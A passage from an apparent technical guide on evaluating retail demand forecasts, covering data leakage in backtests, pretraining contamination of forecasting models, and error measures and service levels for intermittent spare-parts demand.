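Businesses also revise their sales records, often because customers return goods. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026), which uses M5 and Favorita, treats negative sales as returns and sets them to zero. Some systems enter a return on the day the goods come back, which doesn't change earlier figures. Others correct the original sale, so September might show 100 units on 30 September and 92 by November. A backtest run the following year would then train on the 92. The remedy is to save dated copies of the records or, failing that, to leave out the latest days at each origin, when the figures might still be revised.

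### Series that end on different dates

A global model can learn about one series' test period from another series' training data. Suppose it trains on hand-sanitiser sales from two stores, one with records to June 2020 and the other to December 2020. If the planner holds out the last three months of each series, the first store's test period is April to June 2020. The second store's training data run to September 2020, so they include those same months, when the pandemic disrupted sales at both stores.

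Hewamalage and colleagues note that future information can easily leak into a backtest on data from the M3 and M4 competitions, whose series don't share dates. Series within one business usually do share dates, and cutting every series at the same calendar date prevents the leak.

The evidence on the size of this effect comes from outside retail. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which a model forecast metro ridership without having trained on it. The model's MAE was 439 when all series stopped at the same date, and 248 when its training data included bus, train and road traffic from the test months. That is a 43% reduction, but nearly all the training series were closely related to the target.

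Meyer and colleagues then tested a leak that affected only a few of the training series. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, of which only seven were stock indices, and used it to forecast the American S&P 500 index through the crash of early 2020. Extending the training data for those seven indices through the crash lowered the average error up to 1 May by about 12%, and made no difference afterwards. The model with the leak did better during the crash in eight of ten training runs. All ten runs cover the same crash, though, so they provide little evidence about ordinary months.

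### When models get different information

Even without a leak, a comparison can favor one method by giving it more recent data. Hobor and colleagues compared boosted trees with neural networks on daily sales forecasts for 46,841 series over 182 days. The trees forecast one day at a time and received each day's actual sales before forecasting the next, while the neural networks forecast all 182 days at once. XGBoost, the most accurate of the boosted-tree methods, had an RMSE of 4.83 on weekly totals, compared with 7.13 for the best neural network.

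How much daily updates help depends on the series. If sales follow a random walk whose daily changes have a standard deviation of one unit, a naive forecast updated every day has an RMSE of 1. If it is made once for all 182 days, its RMSE is $\sqrt{(1+2+\dots+182)/182} = \sqrt{91.5}$, or about 9.6. If sales scatter independently around a fixed, known level, daily updates don't help. Most products lie between these cases.

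Hobor and colleagues checked whether the difference had hurt the neural networks by giving them daily updates too. The networks did equally well or worse, and the researchers concluded that the gap reflected real differences between the models. The check makes it unlikely that the networks lost for lack of recent data, but it doesn't show how accurate the trees would have been without sales figures after the first day. The researchers report no test of that. Their results therefore support using trees to forecast the next day's sales, but don't settle which model is better for a retailer who must commit to orders half a year ahead.

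Models can also differ in which inputs they accept. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) tested two pretrained models with and without extra inputs such as prices and promotions, using 42 of the 100 forecasting tasks in the *fev-bench* benchmark. They scored each model's forecasts of the range of likely values by how much lower their error was than that of the seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | With extra inputs | Without them |
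|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.0% | 40.9% |
| TabPFN-TS | 42.5% | 34.1% |

Chronos-2 is ahead in both columns, but TabPFN-TS with the inputs beats Chronos-2 without them. A fair comparison of the models therefore gives both the same inputs. To decide which one to use, a planner should also test each with every input it can accept, as long as the business will have that information in time for the forecast.

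### Choosing products by how they turned out

Future information can also enter through the choice of which products to test. Hobor and colleagues excluded products that were unavailable or out of stock during the period they studied, so that the models wouldn't treat a lack of stock as a lack of demand. But a planner can't know at the origin which products the retailer will drop. Products that are about to be dropped often sell badly, and excluding them hides forecasts that would have left the business with unsold stock.

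A fair rule for choosing which series to test uses only what the planner knew at the forecast origin. In *FARE* (2026), an M5 series enters the test at its first week with a listed price and needs 56 days of coverage. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting* leaves out only products with no sales in the training data.

Sometimes the error measure forces researchers to select test periods by their outcomes. In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested how well models rank the next 64 days by the chance of a sale, using M5, Favorita and other data. Their measure is undefined unless the 64 days include both a day with sales and a day without, so they scored only such periods. As they acknowledge, the results don't show whether a model can recognise a period in which nothing will sell, an ability that matters a great deal for spare parts.

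Grouping the results by actual sales, for example by evaluating the best sellers separately, is a less obvious form of the same mistake. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, shows that this grouping makes even a perfect forecast look biased.

Suppose a supermarket has 1,000 products. Half sell 2 units a day on average and half sell 6, and daily sales vary around these averages according to a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The forecast is the true average for every product. On a typical day, the results look like this:

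| Group | Products | Average forecast | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold nothing | 69 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Sold 8 or more | 129 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| Forecast was 2 | 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Forecast was 6 | 500 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The first two rows suggest that the method forecasts too much for slow products and too little for fast ones. The last two show that it does neither. Tichy explains the difference with Bayes' rule, which gives the average forecast $r$ among products that sold $s$ units:

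$$E(r \mid s) = \frac{\sum_r r\,P(s \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_r P(s \mid r)\,P(r)}$$

When $s = 0$, a slow product has a 13.5% chance of selling nothing and a fast one 0.25%, so the average forecast for products that sold nothing is (2 × 0.135 + 6 × 0.0025)/(0.135 + 0.0025), or about 2.1. This average could not be zero, because every product had some chance of selling. The products that sold eight or more are almost all fast products on an unusually good day.

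Judging forecasters only on the products that sold best rewards forecasts that are too high. If the forecaster in this example raised every forecast by half, the average forecast for products that sold eight or more units would be 9.0, close to their actual average of 9.2. But the supermarket would then plan for 9 units of each fast-selling product and sell an average of 6.

Tichy's remedy is to group products by their forecasts and compare each group's average forecast with its average sales. When a planner compares several methods, each method's groups contain different products, so grouping by past sales is simpler. Iyer and Dabbeeru classify items by sales volume and length of history, using only information from before the test. They call an item fast if it was among the items that made up 80% of unit sales in the year before the forecast, and say it has a short history if it first sold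 less than 26 weeks before the forecast.

### Test data in pretraining sets

Information from the future can get into a backtest through a pretrained model's training data. Developers collect this data from public archives, and researchers take test data from the same archives. A model may therefore have been trained on the same 28 days of M5 sales that it is tested on, and cutting the series at the origin doesn't undo that training.

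Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% of 401 data sets had not been used to train or adapt any of them. M5 is one of the data sets that had been used. *AME-TS* (2026) reports that many recent models were trained on M5 and therefore avoids comparing with them on it.

How much a model gains from having seen the data is uncertain. The largest estimates come from *GIFT-Eval*, in which Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) retrained the model Moirai on data that didn't overlap with their tests and compared it with the original. Meyer and colleagues calculate from these results that the original's average percentage error was 8 points lower at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long. The original's advantage was 4 points for the smallest model size and 34 for the largest. These averages are rough, because Meyer and colleagues' table lists six pairs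 of results twice, under different data sets. The original and retrained models were also trained on different collections of data, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. The results in the table concern traffic and taxis, not sales.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati found a much smaller effect in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026). They compared Chronos's performance on 299 stretches of daily rainfall in its training files with its performance on 300 from nearby gauges that weren't listed there. Like sales of a slow product, rainfall is zero on most days. Chronos did slightly worse on the stretches it had trained on, which were harder to forecast. After they adjusted for difficulty, the largest advantage consistent with their data was about 5% to 6% of the model's training loss, a measure of how little probability it gave to what happened.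 The test could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more.

They also added copies of rainfall series to training data and trained several models further on it. The models began to forecast the copied series noticeably better after 8 to 80 exposures, except Moirai, which never did. Chronos's original training probably included each day of these records only about once, which may explain why it gained so little. But TimesFM also learned from series that merely resembled the test series, so a retailer can't assume that the small effect for Chronos on rainfall applies to TimesFM on M5.

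The same problem arises when a planner asks a chatbot to forecast past sales. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) tested two language models on internet search trends from before and after June 2024, the models' knowledge cutoff. The language models' errors rose by about 13% after that date. The errors of two pretrained forecasting models changed by less than 2%, so a harder later period is unlikely to explain the increase.

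### Benchmarks designed to avoid the problem

GIFT-Eval comes with a training collection of about 230 billion data points that doesn't overlap with its tests, but this helps only if developers train on nothing else. Shchur and colleagues, whose benchmark includes M5, ask developers to report which tasks overlap with their training data. They then replace the model's scores on those tasks with those of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. Moirai-2.0 had overlaps on 28% of tasks, TimesFM-2.5 on 10% and Chronos-2 on none. *TS-ICL* (2026) left Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 out of its main comparison because of these overlaps.

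The replacement seems to do little harm, since the ranking stayed the same when Shchur and colleagues omitted Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks that overlapped with any other model's training data. However, the system relies on honest reporting, and several of the benchmark's creators work for Amazon, which also developed the top-ranked model, Chronos-2. The benchmark also doesn't count training on the same data at another frequency as leakage. Meyer and colleagues argue that it should, and they have a good case for sales, because a model trained on daily M5 sales has in effect seen the weekly totals.

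Meyer and colleagues propose that a clean test must use new data, and that the whole test period must come after the last training date of every model in the comparison. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran such a test with data from 2026 and six pretrained models released earlier. The pretrained models won in five of seven groups of series, lost to a simple statistical method on electricity, and did no better than the seasonal naive forecast on exchange rates.

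Moghadasi and Ghaderi's largest gain, 28%, was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, the kind of data that dominated TimesFM's training. A later test period rules out memorised answers, but a model may still do better on familiar kinds of data. If the model was trained on grocery sales, a grocer really does benefit from that familiarity, but it makes the grocer's results misleading for a spare-parts supplier. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used one origin per group and no sales data, so their test doesn't show how large the benefit is in retail.

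Live benchmarks collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) describes one called Impermanent, which uses activity on the software site GitHub. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) presents another. Shchur and colleagues object that developers have to wait months for the results.

A retailer can get much of the benefit by testing on its own unpublished sales from after the model's release, but the test will be short. Timestral came out on 15 October 2026, so a retailer testing it in early December had about 50 days of suitable data, too few for two separate 28-day test periods.

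### A checklist for auditing a backtest

1. Pick one origin, delete all later sales from the raw files, and run the whole program again with the same random seed. If the forecasts change, the program is using future sales.
2. Write down when the business receives each input, including the hour for daily forecasts. Remove any input that arrives after the forecast is due.
3. At each horizon, check that the most recent sales figure the model uses is from the origin or earlier, unless the model uses its own forecasts to fill the gap.
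4. Replace actual weather, prices and promotions with what the business expected at the origin. If no copies of those expectations exist, run the test without these inputs as well, to see how much the result depends on them.
5. Compare an old sales report with the current database for the same months to find out how much the figures have changed.
6. Check that the training data for all products end on the same calendar date.
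7. Confirm that every method had the same origins, horizons and access to new sales.
8. List the products left out of the test, and check that the planner could have applied the rule for excluding them at the origin. Group results by forecasts or past sales, never by sales in the test period.
9. For a pretrained model, look up its training data and release date, then score it separately on unpublished sales from after the release.

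## Which error measure suits products that often sell nothing?

A backtest without leaks can still pick the wrong method if it uses an unsuitable error measure. The risk is greatest for intermittent demand, where a product sells nothing in many periods. For such products, absolute errors can favor a forecast of zero sales, which would leave the shelf empty. Squared errors suit forecasts of average sales, and quantile loss suits forecasts of how much to stock.

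Suppose a spare part sold 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 and 2 units over ten months. A planner compares a constant forecast of zero with a constant forecast of 1.2, the monthly average.

| Forecast | MAE | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 5.60 |
| 1.2 | 1.68 | 4.16 |

The zero forecast has the lower MAE, although a planner who followed it would never order the part. The average has the lower mean squared error (the square of the RMSE).

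### Why the two measures disagree

If the planner raises the zero forecast to 0.1, the error grows by 0.1 in the seven months without sales and shrinks by 0.1 in the three months with sales, so the MAE rises by 0.04. Raising a forecast lowers the MAE only while more than half of the outcomes lie above it, so the median, which is zero here, minimises the MAE.

For squared errors, the mean squared error of a constant forecast $f$ splits into two parts:

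$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f)^2 = s^2 + (\bar{y} - f)^2$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average of the sales and $s^2$ is their variance, which is 4.16 in the example. The second term is zero when $f$ equals the average. Forecasting zero adds $1.2^2 = 1.44$ to the variance, which gives the 5.60 in the table.

For products whose sales scatter evenly around their average, the mean and the median are the same, so the two measures agree on the best forecast. For slow products, the mean and the median differ. *Error measures* gives the example of sales that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.6 units per period. Such a product sells in about 45% of periods, but its median is zero.

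*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) concludes that forecasters need to know in advance either the error measure or the quantity to forecast, such as the mean. Otherwise, a comparison may only show which method happened to forecast the quantity that scores best on that measure.

Squared error has its own weakness, because a few large orders can determine the result. In the example, the month with six units accounts for 55% of the squared error of the 1.2 forecast. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes a class of measures that the mean minimises, so a planner who wants to forecast average sales has alternatives to squared error.

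Scoring totals over the lead time can also reduce the conflict. If each month's sales are an independent draw from the ten values above, the three-month total has a mean of 3.6 and a median of 4. A forecast of zero has an expected absolute error of 3.60, while a forecast of 3.6 has one of 2.94, so the sensible forecast now has the lower MAE. This doesn't help with the slowest products. If a part sells in only one month out of ten, the chance of no sales in three months is 73%, so the median total is still zero.

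### Percentage errors

The absolute percentage error divides the absolute error by actual sales, $|\hat{y}-y|/y$, and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the results. The percentage error is undefined in a month without sales because the divisor is zero. This is the case for the spare part in seven of the ten months.

Some programs leave months without sales out of the MAPE. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) objects that the result doesn't reflect the true errors. With the seven months left out, the constant forecast with the lowest MAPE is 2 units a month, which would exceed total sales over the ten months by 8 units. A forecast of 1,000 units for a month without sales would not affect the score.

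The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides the error by the average of the forecast and actual sales. When sales are zero, every positive forecast has an error of 200%, whether it was 0.01 units or 1,000. If the forecast is also zero, the result is zero divided by zero, which some programs count as a perfect score.

Percentage errors favor low forecasts even when sales are never zero. *Error measures* illustrates this with the roll of a die. The average roll is 3.5, and forecasting 3.5 every time gives an expected MAPE of 71%. Forecasting 2 every time lowers it to 52%, because an error of a given size is a larger percentage of a low roll.

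The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) avoids most divisions by zero by adding up the errors and the sales first:

$$\text{WAPE} = \frac{\sum_i |\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{\sum_i y_i}$$

WAPE is undefined only if the product sold nothing in the whole test period. But it equals the MAE divided by average sales, so it ranks methods for a product exactly as the MAE does. A forecast of zero always has a WAPE of 100%, and in the example, forecasting the average gives a WAPE of 140%.

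### Scaled errors and the M5 measure

Scaled measures divide the errors in the test period by those of the naive forecast in the training data, which are the changes in sales from one period to the next. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) does this with the MAE, and the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) does it with the RMSE:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{test}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{naive}}} \qquad\qquad \text{RMSSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{test}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{naive}}}$$

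Suppose the ten months are the training data and the next ten months repeat them. The denominator is 22/9, or 2.44, for MASE and $\sqrt{108/9}$, or 3.46, for RMSSE. The zero forecast then has a lower MASE than the average (0.49 versus 0.69) but a higher RMSSE (0.68 versus 0.59).

For a product with only isolated sales, a forecast of zero every month has a MASE of about 0.5, meaning about half the error of the naive forecast. The naive forecast repeats the previous month's sales, so it is wrong twice for each isolated sale, once in the month of the sale and again a month later. The zero forecast is wrong only in the month of the sale. A MASE of 0.49 can therefore look impressive for such a product even when the forecast contains no information.

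Hyndman (2006), in *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, proposed MASE for intermittent demand because older measures could give infinite or undefined values. MASE largely solves that problem, but it still favors forecasts of the median because it measures absolute error. Makridakis and colleagues therefore chose RMSSE for M5, since they wanted forecasts of average sales and absolute errors would have given better scores to forecasts near zero.

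M5 combined the scores of all 42,840 series into a weighted RMSSE:

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i \times \text{RMSSE}_i$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on the series' dollar sales in the last 28 days of training data, so errors on products that bring in more money count more. A product that sold nothing in those 28 days gets no weight, even if it sells in the test period. This weighting is reasonable for a supermarket but poor for spare parts, which may sell only a few times a year.

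The M5 organisers also gave equal weight to each of the 12 levels at which they added up sales, so the single series of total sales counts as much as all 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores combined. Those individual series contain most of the zeros but make up only a twelfth of the score, so a team's rank is weak evidence of how well it forecast them.

### Small denominators

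MASE divides by the naive forecast's error, so it can become very large when that error is tiny. Suppose a part sold only one unit in a 24-month training period, somewhere in the middle. Sales changed by one unit in two of the 23 month-to-month comparisons, so the denominator of MASE is 2/23, or 0.087. If the forecasts for the test months miss by one unit on average, the part's MASE is 11.5. Averaged with nine other parts that each have a MASE of 0.7, it raises the overall score from 0.7 to 1.78.

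The denominator is zero if the part sold nothing in training or sold the same amount every month. *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts* (2020) notes that both MASE and RMSSE can be undefined for this reason. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, recommend reporting which series are affected instead of quietly replacing the zero with an arbitrary number.

Zeros from before a product's launch shrink the denominator too, because each one adds a month in which the naive forecast made no error. M5 therefore counted only the days after a product's first sale.

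### Average of ratios or ratio of totals

A planner with many products can either average the products' scaled errors or divide the total error by the total of the denominators. The second option, pooling, makes a very small denominator harmless, but it can change the ranking. In this example, the naive forecast's error in training was 10 units for product A and 1 unit for product B.

| | Error on A | Error on B | Average of the two ratios | Pooled ratio |
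|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 6.0 | 1.5 | (0.60 + 1.50)/2 = 1.05 | 7.5/11 = 0.68 |
| Method Y | 9.0 | 0.8 | (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85 | 9.8/11 = 0.89 |

Method Y scores better on the average, and method X scores better on the pooled ratio. The average counts both products equally, whereas pooling gives product A ten times as much weight as the other product. Neither measure is wrong, but if the ranking depends on which one is used, the planner should decide how much each product matters before looking at the results. Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out that the same difference exists for WAPE.

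### An all-zero forecast against TimesFM-3

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) show in *Foundation or Formula?* how much these choices can affect a modern model's apparent quality. They tested TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, on 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes. These series could not have been in the model's training data.

One process imitates intermittent demand. In each period, a sale occurs with probability 0.3, and its size is one plus a Poisson number with mean four, so average demand is 1.5 units per period. The researchers generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 periods) and forecast the next 12 periods.

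TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 26% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method, but its RMSSE was higher at every length. The researchers then added simple forecasts, including one of zero for every period. They also added Croston's method, which estimates the size of sales and the time between them separately, and several variants of it. The table gives the range of results over the four lengths. Its last column is the average of forecast minus sales, divided by the same denominator as MASE.

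| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every period | 0.668 to 0.718 | 0.785 to 0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683 to 0.780 | 0.774 to 0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its deciles | 0.915 to 1.002 | 0.694 to 0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Average of the history | 0.924 to 0.975 | 0.692 to 0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 |
| Croston's method, corrected for bias | 0.921 to 1.025 | 0.694 to 0.763 | −0.04 to 0.05 |

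The all-zero forecast had the lowest MASE at every length. TimesFM-3 came close because its standard forecast is the median, which is near zero for these series. The model also gives nine deciles, which are estimates of the levels that sales will stay below with probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. When the researchers used the average of these deciles as the forecast, the model was one of the worst in the table by MASE and one of the best by RMSSE. A planner who tests a pretrained model should therefore check which number the software returns as its forecast.

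The results don't show that TimesFM-3 is bad at forecasting intermittent demand. In these series each period is independent of the others, so there is no pattern to find and the average of the history is nearly the best possible forecast. Independence also makes the naive forecast's expected squared error twice the variance, so even a forecaster who knew the true mean would have an RMSSE of about 0.71. Ebrahim and colleagues acknowledge that this process favors simple benchmarks, and they designed this part of the study after seeing the first results. The model might find usable patterns in real demand that has trends or clusters of orders.

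### Do accurate forecasts give better service?

A company that holds spare parts cares whether it can fill orders, and forecast errors measure that only indirectly. Boylan and Syntetos (2006), in *Accuracy and accuracy-implication metrics for intermittent demand*, distinguish measures of forecast error from measures of its consequences for stock and service, and consider both important.

Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, compared the two at a company that supplies spare parts under contract. An order there counts as filled only if every part on it is available. If each part is independently in stock 90% of the time, the company can fill only 59% of orders that list five parts.

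The company's records cover 81 months, and 70% of the monthly figures are zero. The researchers trained 38 methods on the first 69 months, from moving averages and Croston's method to boosted trees and pretrained models. They measured accuracy on total demand over the next six months, the company's lead time. For every method, the same rule then turned the forecasts into a stock target for each part:

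$$S = \hat{\mu}\,(L+R) + z\,\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{L+R}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the forecast of monthly demand, $\hat{\sigma}$ is the method's estimate of how much demand varies, $L$ is the lead time and $R$ is the time between orders, which is one month. The safety factor $z$ is about 0.84 for a service target of 80%.

For the spare part at the start of this section, a forecast of 1.2 units and a $\hat{\sigma}$ of 2.04 give a target of 8.4 + 4.5 = 12.9 units. With the same $\hat{\sigma}$, a forecast of zero gives a target of 4.5 units, although average demand over the seven months is 8.4. The zero forecast has the lower MAE, but it would leave the company short of stock most of the time.

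The researchers replayed 20,330 real orders for 3,828 parts and ranked the methods by the share of orders they could fill completely. The rank correlation between accuracy and service was −0.555 (95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.26), on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation stayed negative for every service target from 70% to 95%. The table shows eight of the methods.

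| Method | MASE | Orders filled completely | Stock relative to the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.803 | 55.8% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 0.895 | 56.7% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 1.044 | 54.4% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 1.147 | 62.7% | 1.00 |
| TSB (a variant of Croston's method) | 1.512 | 79.3% | 1.22 |
| Moirai | 3.321 | 71.9% | 1.38 |
| Croston's method | 3.382 | 85.8% | 1.42 |
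| ADIDA (forecasts totals over longer periods) | 3.548 | 90.6% | 1.49 |

### The role of bias

Chin and colleagues attribute much of the result to bias. In a sample of 500 parts, Croston's method forecast 8.9 units too many per part over 12 months, and TimesFM forecast 8.3 too few. When the methods share a stock rule, forecasts that are too high act as extra safety stock.

A test with a single method supports this explanation. The researchers multiplied TimesFM's forecasts for 500 parts by factors from 0.5 to 2 and measured the service level, which is how often stock covered a part's demand in months when there was any. Accuracy was best at a factor of 0.75, but the service level was 58.5%, compared with 63.6% for the unchanged forecasts. A factor of 1.39 removed nearly all the bias and raised the service level to 67.7%, but it would have required 76% more stock than the unchanged forecasts.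 The researchers calculated that factor from the test demand, so a planner would have to estimate it from earlier data.

The pretrained model Chronos-2 normally rescales each series by subtracting the average of all months, which the zeros pull down. Subtracting the average of only the months with demand, and scaling by the spread of those months, nearly eliminated the bias without retraining. The model's pooled MASE worsened from 0.831 to 0.948, but the share of orders filled completely rose from 54% to 63%, which is still only about as good as the naive forecast.

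Moirai and Croston's method both forecast too much and led to similar amounts of stock, but Croston's method filled 86% of orders and Moirai 72%. The share of orders filled must also have depended on how each method spread the stock across parts.

### How far the result carries

The accuracy measure accounts for part of the conflict. Chin and colleagues ranked the methods by a version of MASE that divides each part's error by the error of a reference forecast, which is six times the average monthly demand in the last three training months. If the reference is exactly right, they use the error in units without dividing it. For a part with no demand in those three months or in the six test months, a forecast total of three units therefore adds 3 to the sum of the scores, and a forecast of zero adds nothing. This favors low forecasts, as absolute errors already do when demand is sparse. The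 correlation of −0.555 is therefore stronger evidence against choosing spare-parts forecasts by MASE than against choosing them by squared error.

The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. The weighted moving average was the most accurate method when the researchers averaged the scores of individual parts, but TimesFM ranked first when they pooled the errors over a slightly different set of parts.

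The result also depends on using the same safety factor, $z$, for every method, since a company could compensate for low forecasts by choosing a higher one. When the researchers gave each method the factor that minimised its costs, the correlation weakened to −0.278 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). With the factor that maximised each method's service, it was −0.384. Even at the largest factor tested, TimesFM and the weighted moving average filled only 57% to 63% of orders, compared with 97% to 98% for the methods that forecast too much. One possible reason is that a method that forecasts almost no demand also estimates little variation, so a higher $z$ adds little stock.

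The relation was weaker or reversed on public data. The public data have no multi-part orders, so the researchers measured service for each part separately. On the company's own data, this measure gave a correlation of −0.582.

| Data | Months without demand | Correlation between accuracy and service |
|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts company | 70% | −0.582 |
| Royal Air Force spare parts, 500 series | 90% | −0.173 |
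| M5, 250 products by month | 33% (about 5% in the final year) | +0.359 |

With 38 methods, a correlation of −0.173 could easily be due to chance. The Royal Air Force data have more zeros than the company's but show a weaker relation, so sparse demand alone doesn't produce the conflict. In the Air Force data, the methods' upward and downward biases roughly balanced. In the M5 data, the more accurate methods tended to give better service, so a grocer has less reason than a spare-parts supplier to distrust an accuracy ranking.

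The researchers also found a correlation of −0.47 on artificial data, which they released so others could verify the analysis. This result isn't evidence from a second business, because they generated the data to resemble the company's records.

### Measuring bias

The simplest measure of bias is the mean error, the average of forecast minus sales. In the ten-month example, it is −1.2 for the zero forecast and 0 for the forecast of average sales, a difference in bias that the MAE does not show.

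The mean error ignores timing, which matters for stock. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) lists a measure called periods in stock. It treats each forecast as a delivery and each sale as a withdrawal, then adds up the running balance over all periods. For the spare part, a forecast of 1.2 gives balances of 1.2, 2.4, −0.4, 0.8 and so on, which total 8. The zero forecast gives a total of −58, because each missed sale lowers the balance in its own period and every later one.

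Bias is hard to detect in sparse data. A common rule in *Error measures* flags a forecast as biased when the sum of its errors consistently exceeds four times its MAE in either direction. If the spare part sells nothing for five months, a forecast of 1.2 per month has errors that sum to 6, which is five times its MAE of 1.2. When 70% of months have no sales and months are independent, this happens in 17% of five-month stretches, even though the forecast is right on average. It is safer to check bias over many products at once, provided the planner also checks groups of similar products, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

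The share of the absolute error that falls in months without sales is a less reliable sign that a forecast is too high. Chin and colleagues found a share of 53% to 54% for Croston's method and its bias-corrected variant, compared with about 26% for the naive forecast. But the unbiased forecast of 1.2 in the ten-month example has a share of 50%, so a share slightly above half doesn't show that a forecast is much too high.

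### Quantile loss

A planner deciding how much to stock needs a level that demand will probably not exceed. Such a level is a quantile. For example, demand stays at or below its 90% quantile in at least 90% of periods. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores a forecast $q$ of the quantile $\tau$:

$$L_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

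With $\tau = 0.9$, a unit of unmet demand adds nine times as much to the loss as a unit left over. With $\tau = 0.5$, both add the same amount, and the loss is half the absolute error. On the ten-month series with $\tau = 0.9$, a forecast of 0 has an average loss of 1.08, and a forecast of 1.2 has 0.84. Any forecast from 4 to 6 has the minimum average loss, 0.48.

If a missed sale costs $c_u$ and an unsold unit costs $c_o$, the planner should set $\tau = c_u/(c_u+c_o)$. For goods that can't be kept, such as fresh bread, the loss is then proportional to the cost of errors. For parts that stay in stock, the forecast has to cover the whole lead time, and a planner who added up monthly quantiles would order too much. If the spare part's months are independent, the 90% quantile is 4 units for one month and 8 for three months, whereas adding up the monthly quantiles gives 12.

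Averaging the loss over several quantiles tests a forecast across the whole range of likely sales. Ebrahim and colleagues did this with nine deciles, scaled like MASE. On the intermittent series, TimesFM-3 scored 0.288 to 0.325, better than the classical methods, which scored 0.341 to 0.380. But the classical methods assumed bell-shaped errors and so allowed for negative sales. Forecasts that simply used the deciles of each product's own sales history scored 0.282 to 0.314, slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length. These deciles are therefore an easy-to-compute and demanding benchmark for range forecasts, as the naive forecast is for single-number forecasts.

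### Simulating the cost of stock

The most direct way to compare forecasting methods is to simulate the company's ordering rule on each method's forecasts and add up the cost of holding stock and running out. Iyer and Dabbeeru cite a proposal by Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow to choose forecasting models by this cost. A simulation can also show that a difference in accuracy has no effect. If a supplier sells a part only in boxes of 12 and the shelf is empty, forecasts of 7 and 11 units lead to the same order.

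The result also depends on assumptions outside the forecasts, such as the cost of a missed sale, which the planner often has to guess, and the starting stock. In the replay by Chin and colleagues, each method began with its full stock target on hand, and the first new delivery came six months later. When a method set high targets, sales in those six months therefore came from a large stock that a real company would have had to buy.

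*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) compares error measures with total stock costs for simulated parts that all have the same price, unit cost and lead time. This simplification can remove differences that matter in a real warehouse, where a shortage of an expensive part with a long lead time can cost more than many shortages of cheap ones.

Another limit is that recorded sales leave out customers who found the shelf empty. A simulation that treats these sales as demand understates how much stock the company needs, so it favors methods that forecast too low.

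A planner can deal with some of this uncertainty by first choosing a few methods based on squared error, bias and quantile loss, and then simulating them under several plausible costs and lead times. For a fair comparison, each method should have its own safety factor, chosen on data from before the test period. The planner can then compare how much stock each method needs to reach the same level of service.

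## Does a backtest predict the error that follows?

A planner can use a backtest to estimate how large next year's errors will be, or to find the method whose errors will be smallest. A backtest can do one of these well and the other badly. Suppose methods A, B and C will have MAEs of 10, 11 and 12 next year, and the planner runs two different backtests:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE next year | 10.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
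| Estimate from backtest 1 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| Estimate from backtest 2 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

Backtest 1's error estimates are off by less than half a unit on average, so they are a good guide to how much safety stock the business needs, but they wrongly rank method B ahead of method A. Backtest 2's estimates are off by 3 units for every method but still rank the methods correctly.

The evidence suggests that backtests are better for avoiding bad methods than for finding the best one. Their estimates of how large future errors will be can be far off when sales patterns change.

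### Estimating the size of the error

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 ways of estimating a model's future error on 62 real series. Each method made its estimate from the first 70% of a series. The researchers then trained the model on that 70% and measured its true error on the last 30%. The model was a rule-based regression that forecast one period ahead. Two other models led to similar conclusions.

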